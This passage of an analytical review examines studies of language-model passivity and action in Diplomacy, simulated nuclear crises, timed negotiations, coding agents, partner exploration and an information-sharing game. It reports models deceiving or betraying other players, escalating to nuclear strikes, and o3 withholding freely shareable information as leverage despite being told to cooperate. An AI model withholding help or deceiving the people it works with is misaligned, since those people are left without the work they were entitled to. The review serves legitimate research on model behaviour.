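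Better execution can also lower the hold rate directly, because the harness turns failed orders into holds. If all rejected orders (6 to 14% of the total) became holds under the baseline, and version 3 eliminated the rejections, that would explain at most 14 of the 35 percentage points by which Mistral-Small's holds fell, leaving timeouts aside. But if rejections continued at the same rate under version 3, they could account for a quarter to more than half of the remaining holds.

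Duffy and colleagues mostly used Mistral-Small and Devstral-Small as opponents, and acknowledge that these may not represent the full range of play. A power that sends its armies forward leaves its own centres exposed, which is less dangerous when its neighbours seldom attack, so Version 3 might do worse against a player such as o3. The result supports only the claim that Devstral-Small did better against weak opponents when the prompt pushed it to attack.

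### Copying earlier orders

Duffy and colleagues noticed that orders from previous rounds seemed to influence models' choices, so they removed the record of past orders from the prompt for writing new ones. More of Devstral-Small's orders then succeeded, even though the change added no advice. The team measured the success of orders in this test, not wins or holds.

A shorter prompt might have helped by itself, since Duffy and colleagues found that orders succeeded less often as the prompt grew longer. But repeating the list of legal moves made the prompt longer and still helped, which makes copying more plausible. Replacing the record with irrelevant text of the same length would test this better.

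If models do copy their earlier orders, the rules of the game would lead them to hold more often. An army in Paris can legally repeat an order to hold, but once it has moved to Burgundy, it can't repeat the move from Paris. If the model gives that order anyway, the harness may enter a hold instead. That hold becomes part of the record, where the model can copy it. Much of a model's passivity late in a game could then come from a few early holds, even if the model has no general preference for waiting.

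### Why do models hold so much?

Duffy and colleagues suggest that models may hold so often because their training data contains little Diplomacy strategy. Training on the game helps. *DipLLM* reports strong play after relatively little fine-tuning. In Good Start Labs' *Diplomacy RL*, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters learned by playing France against six copies of Grok 4 Fast, with a reward for gaining centres. Over 25 rounds of training, its average rose from 3.93 to 4.87 centres.

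These results don't show that models hold because they lack knowledge, since rewarding a model for captures would also reduce any learned reluctance to attack. The slogans in version 3 teach almost no strategy, so if missing knowledge caused most of the holds, it must have been simple enough to supply in a few lines, such as the fact that a power has to expand to win. But the printed baseline prompts already tell the model to expand aggressively and to settle for nothing less than 18 centres.

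Models may also understand the board poorly. *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work* (Duffy, 2025) reports that the project's first version gave models long tables of territories, units and possible moves. The models responded with random actions, many of them against the rules, and play improved only after the team rewrote the board as plain text. Confusion alone, then, doesn't seem to produce holds. Paquette and colleagues found an average of 26 possible orders per unit, so a model choosing among them at random would hold only a few percent of the time. To reach a hold rate of 58.9%, a confused model must also treat holding as the safe choice.

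That default could come from caution learned in post-training. The best hint comes from GPT-5, which according to Every went from "a patsy" to "a formidable contender" with the aggressive prompt. GPT-5 is much more capable than Mistral-Small, so its earlier weak play is less likely to have come from not knowing how to attack. However, Every gives no hold rates for GPT-5, and the aggressive prompt may also have improved its execution.

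Other behaviour in the same games does not look cautious. In one game, Kimi-K2, a Chinese open model, played France and threatened Italy until Italy withdrew its armies, then invaded anyway. In another, it played Turkey against o3's Russia and gave up Constantinople when it could have defended it. Two games with different starting positions are weak evidence, but they suggest that Kimi-K2's boldness depends on its opponent.

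Breaking a promise does not necessarily show boldness, since the promise may have been to act. Duffy and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether four models kept the promises they made in negotiations. The models broke 60 to 78% of their promises to join an attack or support another power, but only 10 to 49% of their promises to defend others, refrain from attacking or stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models understand which promises limit their freedom most.

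Plain inaction would produce much the same pattern. The judge counted failure to act as a broken promise, so a unit that holds breaks any promise to attack and keeps any promise not to. Mistral-Small, which had the 58.9% hold rate, broke 78% of its promises to join attacks. Counting what its units did instead would show how often they switched to another action and how often they held.

These explanations are compatible. The models' strong response to prompts fits holding as a shallow default better than as a deep disposition. But the prompts mixed instructions with information and examples, and nobody has compared the hold rates of a base model and its post-trained version, so the source of the default remains uncertain.

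### Tests with later models

Two follow-ups from 2026 are relevant to these explanations, although neither reports hold rates under different prompts. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) analysed two Diplomacy training runs. A Qwen3 model improved in one and stalled in the other. The runs first differed in how the model used the tool that ends a phase of the game, which it never learned to use properly in the stalled run. As with invalid orders, failing to operate the software limited how the model played.

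In the successful run, the model increasingly wrote in the style of Napoleon and used royal titles. This style resembles the "conquistadors" slogan, but no prompt asked for it. The role-play may have helped the model play boldly, or it may just have developed alongside better play.

Yan and colleagues then added descriptions of ten of the behaviours they had found, such as building coalitions and exchanging favours, to the prompt of a Qwen3 model without Diplomacy training. Its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65, with ten games per condition. They report p = 0.006, but if the stated spreads are standard deviations, that value matches twenty games per condition. With ten, p would be about 0.05 to 0.07. The evidence that the prompt helped is therefore weaker than it looks. As with version 3, several changes were made at once, so we can't tell which of the ten behaviours made a difference,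 if any did.

More recent models still make mistakes about what happens on the board. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the current board and every player's orders and asked for the next board, which the rules fully determine. In movement phases, GPT-6-Sol got the whole board right 10.1% of the time and GPT-6-Luna 3.4%. This measure is strict because one misplaced unit makes the whole board wrong. Scored unit by unit over all phases, GPT-6-Sol reached 96.3 out of 100 and GPT-6-Luna 90.8.

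Qwen3-8B, a small model, did better after fine-tuning on 20,000 Diplomacy examples, half of which included every player's orders. It got 30.8% of the boards in movement phases right. So a lack of training on Diplomacy seems to limit models' grasp of the board, which fits Duffy and colleagues' explanation.

It is less clear that a poor grasp of the game makes models passive. A real player doesn't know the other powers' orders in advance. When Ni and colleagues withheld those orders, no model predicted the results of movement phases better than a simple baseline in which the player's own orders were carried out and everyone else did nothing. They also had an agent play games in which GPT-6-Sol predicted the results of each turn, and then ran the same orders in the real game engine. The plans succeeded more often in the predictions than in the real game. By the decision rule, a player who overestimates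 the chance of success should attack too much, not too little.

### Claude's reluctance to betray

Anthropic's Claude models showed a different kind of restraint in the project's public games, according to Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* (2025). They kept preferring peace when it meant certain defeat, and kept cooperating when they needed to deceive others to survive. In Duffy and colleagues' data, other models rated their rivals as more hostile the more centres they themselves owned, but Claude Opus 4 did not.

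Refusing to betray other players limits which actions a player takes but doesn't favour inaction over action, so it isn't passivity in the sense used here. A player can move every unit on every turn, attack declared enemies and support allies without breaking a promise. Keeping a promise often requires action, as when a player has promised to support an ally's attack and holding would betray that ally.

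Claude's results also show little sign of general inaction. In Every's 20-game comparison, a version of Claude Sonnet 4 was the best model without the aggressive prompts. Claude did not always stay with its allies either. Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?* describes a game in which o3 persuaded Claude to abandon its ally, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the hope of a four-way draw. o3 then eliminated Claude and won.

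Loyalty can still be a mistake if the goal is to win, but a prompt that warns about the consequences of inaction is the wrong remedy. The prompt would have to encourage deception, and a developer may well prefer a model that loses board games over one that learns to deceive its partners.

Promises of peace could still lead to holding indirectly, if a model runs out of neighbours it is willing to attack. If so, holds should be rarer in games without messages, where models can't make agreements. Duffy and colleagues ran such games with o3 and Kimi-K2, but compared scores rather than hold rates. o3 led by 3.1 points without messages (p = 0.021) and by 0.65 with them (p = 0.79). The researchers suggest that good relations had made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies. But judging by the two p-values, the change in o3's lead is well within the margin of error.

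## Simulated crises and negotiations: what a deadline changes

The Diplomacy prompts told models to stop holding. A deadline can get a model to act without that instruction, because it changes the consequences of waiting. In a simulated nuclear crisis, a model that mostly held back in open-ended games used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline. In a simulated job negotiation, models nearly always ran out of time when they knew only the overall time limit, but reached far more deals when they could see the seconds remaining. These similar results probably have different causes.

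### A nuclear crisis with and without a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. One state has better technology and more warheads, and the other has a much larger army. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

On every turn, each model assesses the situation and predicts its opponent's next move. It then announces an intended action and chooses an actual one, which can be different. Both sides choose at the same time. The 30 possible actions range from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities, with protests, sanctions and conventional war in between.

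The models see only a verbal description of each action, but the software assigns each one a hidden number. A full-scale conventional assault is 80, moving tactical nuclear weapons forward is 175, a first nuclear strike on a military target is 450, and all-out nuclear war is 1,000. The side with the higher number generally gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game outright. Otherwise, the side ahead on the last turn wins.

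In nine open-ended games, the models were told only that play would stop after 40 turns. The other twelve games had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. The table's win counts exclude games between copies of the same model.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action without | Average action with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |
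| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |

Only GPT-5.2 changed its behaviour much. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one.

In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 usually said it would show restraint and then did, and its opponents learned that they could escalate without a strong response. Across the tournament it made 241 conditional threats, compared with Claude's 34, but it rarely followed through. It often identified the problem. In one game it wrote that its opponent was interpreting restraint as weakness, but it stayed restrained.

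With a deadline, the same reputation helped GPT-5.2. In one 20-turn game it held back for 18 turns, then ordered several tactical nuclear strikes on turn 19, just after Gemini had predicted a conventional mobilisation. GPT-5.2 therefore won partly because its opponents didn't predict that it would escalate. Holding back may also have been sensible while the deadline was still far off.

### Was the restraint excessive?

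Restraint was a mistake by the game's own scoring. Territory goes to whoever escalates further, so the rules all but guarantee that a restrained player loses to an aggressive one. But the models could not see the numbers used for scoring, and Payne acknowledges that the code contains no explicit instruction to maximise territory, power or security. In one game, GPT-5.2 described its aim as recovering territory while avoiding nuclear war. A leader who would rather lose a border dispute than risk nuclear war is not making a mistake, and the score doesn't count civilian deaths.

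GPT-5.2 also acted. Its median peak of 175 means that it typically moved nuclear weapons forward at some point, although *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) calls it "reliably passive" without a deadline. Its average action of 78 is close to a full-scale conventional assault, though a few high numbers can raise an average. The list of actions doesn't include waiting. The nearest choices are returning all forces to their positions before the crisis and making a formal protest.

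No model chose any of the eight actions that concede something to the opponent, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 was restrained but never conceded, so a general preference for peace would describe its behavior poorly. Payne suggests that training may leave models able to escalate but not to give in, or that models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The scenarios encourage the latter, since several state that backing down will invite further challenges.

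### A high threshold from training?

Payne attributes GPT-5.2's restraint to training on human ratings. Raters reward harmless and diplomatic answers, so a model may come to value de-escalation for its own sake. Payne thinks the deadline games suggest that this training sets a high threshold for escalation but doesn't prohibit it. On this view, training also affects how the model escalates once it crosses that threshold. GPT-5.2 described its strikes as limited to military targets, and it never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war.

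Payne says that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this, because outsiders don't know the details of the training and GPT-5.2's base model may differ from the others in relevant ways. But developers commonly train chat assistants on human ratings, and Claude and Gemini still escalated readily in the open-ended games, so such training alone can't have produced GPT-5.2's restraint. Something more specific to GPT-5.2 must have contributed.

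The evidence for lasting constraints is weak. Claude, which Payne calls a calculating hawk, never chose all-out nuclear war either. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, and only once in the whole tournament, so we can infer little about GPT-5.2 in particular from the fact that it didn't. Payne also writes that GPT-5.2 never explicitly threatened civilians. But it won one game by choosing an action described as "Target major cities; demand surrender", so its careful language about military targets did not always match its actions.

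The threshold is more plausible. In the formula for waiting, it corresponds to a strong leaning against escalation with some response to the stakes. The deadline also changed the stakes, so by the tests for depth described earlier, GPT-5.2's response to the deadline doesn't show that the leaning was shallow.

### The deadline or the scenario?

Payne attached the deadlines to particular scenarios and acknowledges that this makes it impossible to fully isolate the effect of time. The scenarios differ in other ways that could make a model more aggressive.

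| Scenario | Deadline | What the models read | GPT-5.2's highest actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance | none | inaction will look like weakness to allies | 125–250 |
| Power transition | none | backing down or failing to assert itself will harm its status | 175–450 |
| Minerals | 15 turns | whoever holds more territory at the end takes everything | 450–725 |
| Standoff | 12 turns | each day of inaction strengthens the opponent | 850–950 |
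| Regime survival | 20 turns | defeat destroys the state, so it must consider all options | 725–1,000 |
| First strike | 15 turns | hesitation means annihilation, and success requires nuclear action | 950–1,000 |

A model that launches nuclear weapons in the first-strike scenario may just be following the prompt. The minerals scenario is more informative because it doesn't mention nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 still used them in both of its games there and won both. On the last turn of one game, it reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover". But this scenario also defines exactly what counts as winning, so it adds a clear goal as well as a deadline.

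The alliance scenario contains a warning about inaction, but the warning alone was not enough to make GPT-5.2 escalate. A known final turn was not enough either. When GPT-5.2 played the scenario against itself, one side slowly lost ground for 40 turns, and neither side did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons. But the losing side was only slightly behind, so it had less reason to gamble than a model facing total defeat.

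Payne also mentions earlier runs of the first-strike scenario in which the software did not enforce the deadline. GPT-5.2 de-escalated in those runs, although it was told in the prompt that survival depended on striking first. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, and it suggests that the deadline was the cause. But Payne gives no counts for these runs and leaves them out of the main results.

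The number of games is also small. GPT-5.2 won none of its four open-ended games and six of its eight deadline games. If deadlines made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test). The evidence that its behaviour changed is stronger. Against other models, it used nuclear weapons in one of four open-ended games and all eight deadline games (p ≈ 0.02). Both calculations treat the games as independent, and neither separates the effect of a deadline from that of the scenario that came with it.

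Accidents also affected the results. When a model chooses an action at the nuclear level, the software has a 5 to 15% chance of replacing it with one that is one to three steps more severe. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, an accident had raised a lower choice, once from 950 and once from 725. The LessWrong critique *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that these accidents only escalate and that both games ended immediately. Gemini lost both, so accidents may have contributed to two of GPT-5.2's six wins. They don't explain its change in behaviour, because using the actions it chose on those two turns lowers its median peak with a deadline from 900 to about 790, still far above 175.

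### Other wargames show little passivity

Researchers who simulate crises have mostly worried that models are too aggressive. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which eight agents, each representing a country, went through a 14-day crisis and chose from 27 actions. All five models tested escalated at first, even from a neutral starting position. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that some models used nuclear weapons.

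*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common in that experiment and that nuclear attacks were rare outliers. It also cites similar results from Xu and colleagues for 12 newer models.

A comparison with people gives a better standard. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. The models were not necessarily wrong to be more aggressive, but this result is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to do too little.

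Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the training data. Public writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less about how to de-escalate or accept defeat. This could help explain why no model in Payne's games made a concession, but not why GPT-5.2, which presumably learned from much of the same writing, was so restrained without a deadline.

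In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suggest that the game's goals matter more. In their wargame, two nuclear states in a border dispute repeatedly avoided war, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When they instead told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the game ended in nuclear use. They present this as a hypothesis because they ran each version only a few times and their players wrote their own moves, while Payne's picked from a list.

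If they are right, some of GPT-5.2's restraint may have come from not having a clear goal. A model that hasn't been told what counts as winning has little reason to take a large risk. The minerals scenario gave GPT-5.2 a reason, and the deadline may have mattered mainly because it set when the goal had to be met.

### Cooperating when the game is about to end

An earlier experiment found the opposite response to a short horizon. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

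Players knew the probability that the match would end after each round. The longer a match is likely to last, the more a player gains from keeping an opponent's trust. Suppose the opponent plays tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. With a 75% chance of ending after each round, a match lasts 1.33 rounds on average. Always cooperating then earns an average of 3 × 1.33 = 4 points, while always defecting earns 5 in the first round and an average of 0.33 afterwards, or 5.33 in total. The table gives these expected scores, ignoring the tournament's cap of 30 rounds, and how often two models cooperated across all their opponents.

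| Chance that each round is the last | Score from always cooperating | Score from always defecting | GPT-4o mini cooperated | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 88% | 85% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 87% | 77% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 96% | 2% |

Gemini switched to defecting when that became the better choice. GPT-4o mini cooperated even more, and the tournament, which replaced weaker players with copies of stronger ones, soon eliminated it. One explanation it gave for its choice included the 75% chance of ending, followed by an argument for building trust in case the game continued. It evidently had the information but didn't draw the right conclusion from it.

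The result shows that a short horizon doesn't automatically make a model aggressive, although cooperating isn't the same as being passive. GPT-5.2 may have responded differently because it is newer and more capable. The prisoner's dilemma also ended differently. No round was certain to be the last, and a player who was behind didn't lose everything when the match stopped.

Payne and Alloui-Cros describe each company's models as having a distinctive "strategic fingerprint", and Payne sees striking parallels in the crisis games. OpenAI's models look restrained in both studies, but Claude fits the pattern less well. In a further tournament, Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving of the three models and cooperated 63% of the time right after an opponent had exploited it, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 won its crisis games by out-escalating its opponents. The models also come from different generations,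 and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so the comparison is weak evidence of a stable disposition.

### Running out of time in a negotiation

In both these games, a model could count turns or read the odds of another round. Real deadlines usually run on a clock, and a language model has no built-in sense of how much time has passed. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Temporal Awareness Failures in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tested whether this makes models miss deals.

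Two copies of a model negotiated a job offer, one as the employer and one as the candidate. They had to agree on seven issues, such as salary, location and holidays, and each copy had a private table of points. They had 240, 300 or 360 seconds, and each message used up time as if someone were speaking it at 150 words a minute. In one condition, the copies knew only the total limit. In the other, they also saw the remaining time on every turn.

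| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Deals with only the total limit known | Deals with the remaining time shown |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0% | 8% |
| 300 seconds | 1% | 33% |
| 360 seconds | 11% | 56% |
| All limits | 4% | 32% |

The offers hardly changed when agents could see the time, but the odds of acceptance were more than six times as high. Agents that kept bargaining were still active, but they left the default of no deal in place, which was usually a mistake. The final offers were worth about 9,700 points to each side on average, more than twice the 4,500 points that each could get by walking away.

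The agents seemed willing to agree. When Sehgal and colleagues limited the number of messages instead of the time, 98 to 100% of negotiations ended in a deal. They also removed the simulated speaking time, and every negotiation with a limit of 120 seconds or more then succeeded, with or without a countdown. The agents could reach a deal but did not speed up when time was short. This supports the idea that a model may sometimes seem passive because it doesn't track how much time is left.

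However, the missing clock is only part of the problem. The agents knew the speaking rate, so they could have estimated the time. A typical message of 93 words takes about 37 seconds, so about six messages fit in 240 seconds. With a limit of six messages, 98% of negotiations succeeded, but with 240 seconds and a countdown, only 8% did. The agents apparently struggled to plan around a limit in seconds even when they could see the time left.

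Sehgal and colleagues also replaced the countdown with a reminder on every turn that the deadline was approaching and that the agent should "act with urgency". Agents reached more deals with the reminder than with the countdown, even though it didn't include the time remaining. The reminder is partly an order, so the agents may simply have obeyed it. It also appeared from early in the negotiation, when the deadline wasn't close. The study reports an increase in the number of deals, but a hurried agent could accept a poor one.

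The effect varied between models. With a countdown, GPT-4.1's deal rate rose from 45% to 72% and GPT-5-mini's from 12% to 27%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed almost no deals either way, and Qwen3-8B without reasoning stayed at about 31%. Only five of the ten comparisons were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In a harder negotiation about hiring an animator, GPT-5.1-chat-latest never reached a deal without the countdown and reached one at most 5% of the time with it.

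Losing track of time is a poor explanation for GPT-5.2's restraint in the crisis games or for the holds in Diplomacy, because time passed in numbered turns in both. It matters more for assistants with real-time deadlines, and showing them the time may be enough to fix it.

### Information or pressure?

A deadline can change a model's decision because the model learns something from it about the consequences of waiting. Urgent language may also pressure the model to act whether or not time is short. In the crisis games, new scenarios introduced the information and the pressure together. The negotiation study partly separated them, but its urgent reminder never appeared when there was clearly plenty of time.

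A better experiment would show the remaining time in every version and vary both the amount of time and the wording. The agents in the negotiation would have either one minute or one hour left, and would see either a plain countdown or a countdown plus an urgent reminder. An agent that has a reasonable offer but might still get a better one should respond as follows.

| Time left | Wording | Agent that uses the deadline as information | Agent that responds only to pressure |
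|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | plain | accepts | keeps bargaining |
| One minute | urgent | accepts | accepts |
| One hour | plain | keeps bargaining | keeps bargaining |
| One hour | urgent | keeps bargaining | accepts |

The first and last rows distinguish the two explanations, though both will probably apply in part to a real model. The researchers should also compare the points earned, because an agent that accepts every offer immediately would close every deal but negotiate badly.

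For the crisis game, League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model and one scenario, varying the goals and the way models enter their moves. The same design could vary the deadline, with half the games ending on turn 15 and half on turn 40. The rest of the scenario would stay the same, and the opponent would be scripted so that it never gets better at exploiting restraint. The researchers could also start the last few turns with the model either ahead or behind. If territory on the final turn decides the winner, a model that is behind has a reason to gamble as the deadline approaches. One that is safely ahead should hold its position, so a model that escalates in both cases is responding to deadline pressure.

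## Agent tasks in the laboratory: stalling, settling early and acting too much

In Diplomacy and the crisis games, a model may hold back to bluff, keep a promise or seek peace. Laboratory agent tasks remove most of these reasons. The model takes a step, sees the result and takes the next one, and researchers usually know which steps would have worked better. Some early reasoning models planned when they should have tried something, and some models withheld information they could have shared without penalty. Models also do badly while acting on every turn, because they settle on one partner too soon, keep changing their answers, or choose whichever option is marked on the screen.

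### Planning instead of acting

In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) studied agents that fix software bugs. These agents could easily check a guess about a bug by running the code at any time, but some instead wrote longer and longer plans and carried out little of them. The paper calls this analysis paralysis.

The researchers gave 19 models problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults reported in software projects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read about 4,000 records of the agents' work and scored each from 0 to 10 for how far the agent relied on its own reasoning instead of results from the computer. It had no information about which fixes had worked. Four experts scored 20 of the records by hand, and their scores agreed closely with Claude's.

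Models with higher scores solved fewer problems. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and about 16 points lower among other models. Reasoning models scored 3.5 on average and other models 2.2, a smaller gap than the "nearly three times higher" stated in the paper's introduction.

The score rises when an agent stalls, but also when it makes either of two other errors. It may act too fast, issuing several commands at once without waiting for the result of the first, or stop early because it has decided without checking that its work is done. A prompt that urges the agent to act might fix the stalling but make the other two errors worse.

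Comparing models can't show that overthinking causes failure either. Smaller models had higher overthinking scores, but they might have failed anyway because they understood the code poorly. Comparing one model's attempts at the same problem is more informative. With low reasoning effort, OpenAI's o1 solved 21.0% of the problems. When Cuadron and colleagues ran it twice on each problem and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score, it solved 27.3%, and with three attempts 30.3%. Two attempts at low effort cost $800, compared with $1,400 for one attempt at high effort, which solved 29.1%. Choosing between the low-effort attempts at random would have left the figure at about 21%, so the score helps predict which attempt worked. But an agent stuck for some other reason may start planning because it has run out of things to try, and making it plan less would not help.

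Stalling also depended little on how much a model reasoned. o1 scored slightly lower with high effort (2.4) than with low effort (2.8). The way it issued commands mattered more. When o1 could call tools through a built-in interface instead of writing commands as text, its score fell from 2.43 to 1.05 and its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7%. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the interface explains the whole improvement, since it helped much less on another benchmark. Still, some of the apparent reluctance to act may have been trouble with the command format, much as invalid orders became holds in Diplomacy. These figures come from early reasoning models, so they are weak evidence of how often current agents stall.

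### Settling on a partner too early

An agent can act on every turn and still learn too little. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model send 50 simple arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two partners. The model didn't know that partner A was right 60% of the time and partner B 50%. Before each choice, it saw how often it had asked each partner and how often each had been right.

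A sensible agent tries both for a while and then mostly uses A. GPT-4, GPT-5 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B tended to pick one partner within the first few rounds and keep it almost to the end. In many of the 30 runs that partner was B. The prompt had even stated that a partner with very few attempts might be underexplored.

Choi and colleagues cite earlier studies in simpler settings, by Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024) and Nie and colleagues (2025), in which models also explored too little when choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. One possible cause is greedy choice, which means always taking the option with the best record so far. Suppose a greedy agent asks each partner one question, and A answers incorrectly while B answers correctly. This happens 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time. A's record is now 0%, and B's can never fall that low because B has one correct answer,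 so the agent never asks A again.

The standard remedy is to add a bonus for options that the agent has seldom tried. The version that Choi and colleagues used as a reference, called UCB (upper confidence bound), scores each partner as

success rate + √(ln *t* / *n*)

where *t* is the number of rounds so far and *n* is how often the agent has asked that partner. Suppose that after 11 rounds B has been right 5 times out of 10 and A has been wrong on its only attempt. B scores 0.5 + √(2.40/10) = 0.99 and A scores 0 + √2.40 = 1.55, so the agent gives A another try.

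Greedy choice doesn't explain everything the models did. Qwen often gave nearly all its questions to A, even when A was right only 10% of the time and B was right 50% of the time. A greedy agent that had tried both partners would usually have switched to B. Qwen may have been repeating its previous choice or preferring the first name on the list.

The agent's mistake here was committing before it knew enough, not failing to act. The task had no option to wait, and the agent handed over a question in every round. A cost-of-inaction prompt would not correct this mistake, and could even encourage early commitment by making the agent hurry. The agent is neglecting the value of information, as in the earlier example of asking a question before acting. Trying A again may lose something now, but the result improves all the later choices.

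Choi and colleagues also tested what Qwen needed to explore properly, this time with one partner who was right 60% of the time and another who was right 40% of the time. They counted a run as stuck on the worse partner if Qwen chose that partner in most of the last ten rounds.

| What Qwen saw | Runs stuck on the worse partner |
|---|---|
| Each partner's record | 50% |
| The record and the UCB formula | 23% |
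| The record and UCB scores from a calculator | 0% |

An agent that chose a partner by coin toss and never switched would get the first figure. When the prompt included the calculated scores, Qwen did about as well as the algorithm itself, so it was able to switch from its first partner. It apparently couldn't work out for itself when to test the other one. The paper argues that prompting alone cannot fix poor exploration. That seems right for general advice to explore, but a prompt with the calculated scores was enough.

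More capable models have the problem too, although GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two. In a later test, four different models worked on graduate-level science questions and could consult one another. Although all four were prompted to balance trying new partners against using good ones, GPT-5 consulted Qwen2.5-7B, a far weaker model, in 294 of 297 interactions. In another test, ten agents each held a different passage of text, and the useful passages moved to different agents with every question. Agents did worse when they chose their own partners than when the software picked partners at random.

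### Withholding help that is free to give

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, designed a game in which agents have no reason to hold back. Ten agents, all copies of one model, each start with some of 100 pieces of information. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces. In each of 20 rounds, agents can request pieces, send pieces and hand in finished tasks, all free and without limit. An agent that sends a piece also keeps it. The agents are told to maximise the group's total revenue and to cooperate.

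In the decision rule, the loss *L* from sending a correct piece is zero, so sending is better than not sending whenever it might help. This makes excessive passivity easier to judge here than in most other experiments, because an agent that ignores a request is too passive by the task's stated standard.

A simple program completed 204 tasks on average by requesting everything it needed, answering every request and handing in tasks immediately. Among the eight models, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 161. OpenAI's o3 completed only 34, while the weaker o3-mini completed 103.

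A low total could mean that the agents don't help one another or that they manage their own tasks badly. To find out which, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, the software sent every request, so the agents only had to answer. In the other, it answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to ask and hand in their work. The table gives completed tasks as a share of the 204.

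| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

o3 and GPT-5-mini could clearly run their own tasks, but they achieved little when all they had to do was help. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem. It usually helped when another agent asked, but it did badly when it had to do the asking.

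Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, GPT-5-mini and o3-mini fail mainly because they don't cooperate. This is doubtful for o3-mini, because it answered 95% of the requests it received in the ordinary game, where nothing was automated, and an unwilling agent would not do that. When software made the requests, it asked every holder of every missing piece in every round, so the agents probably faced many more requests at once, and o3-mini may have failed to keep up. That could also partly explain the result for the other two, although they answered only 60% and 45% of requests in the ordinary game.

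In 39% of its private notes, o3 discussed withholding information or using it as leverage, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did so in theirs. Yadav and colleagues see this as deliberate strategy rather than a misunderstanding. But in one note, o3 recommends waiting before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", although a sender loses nothing by sending. So o3 may have partly misunderstood the rules and treated information as goods to trade.

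They then tried three changes. The first spelled out the best policy in three steps: request what you need, send what others request, and hand in tasks as soon as you can. The second paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared, a tenth of what a finished task earned. The third hid the other agents' earnings, along with public messages and the agent's own earlier notes. The table converts the reported changes into shares of the 204 tasks for the six models that had the most room to improve.

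| Model | Original game | Steps spelled out | Payment for sharing | Others' earnings hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 31% | 49% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 77% | 67% | 57% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 63% | 60% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 82% | 67% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 10% | 7% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 37% | 33% | 32% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed under any of them, and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 15% fewer tasks when it couldn't see how the others were doing.

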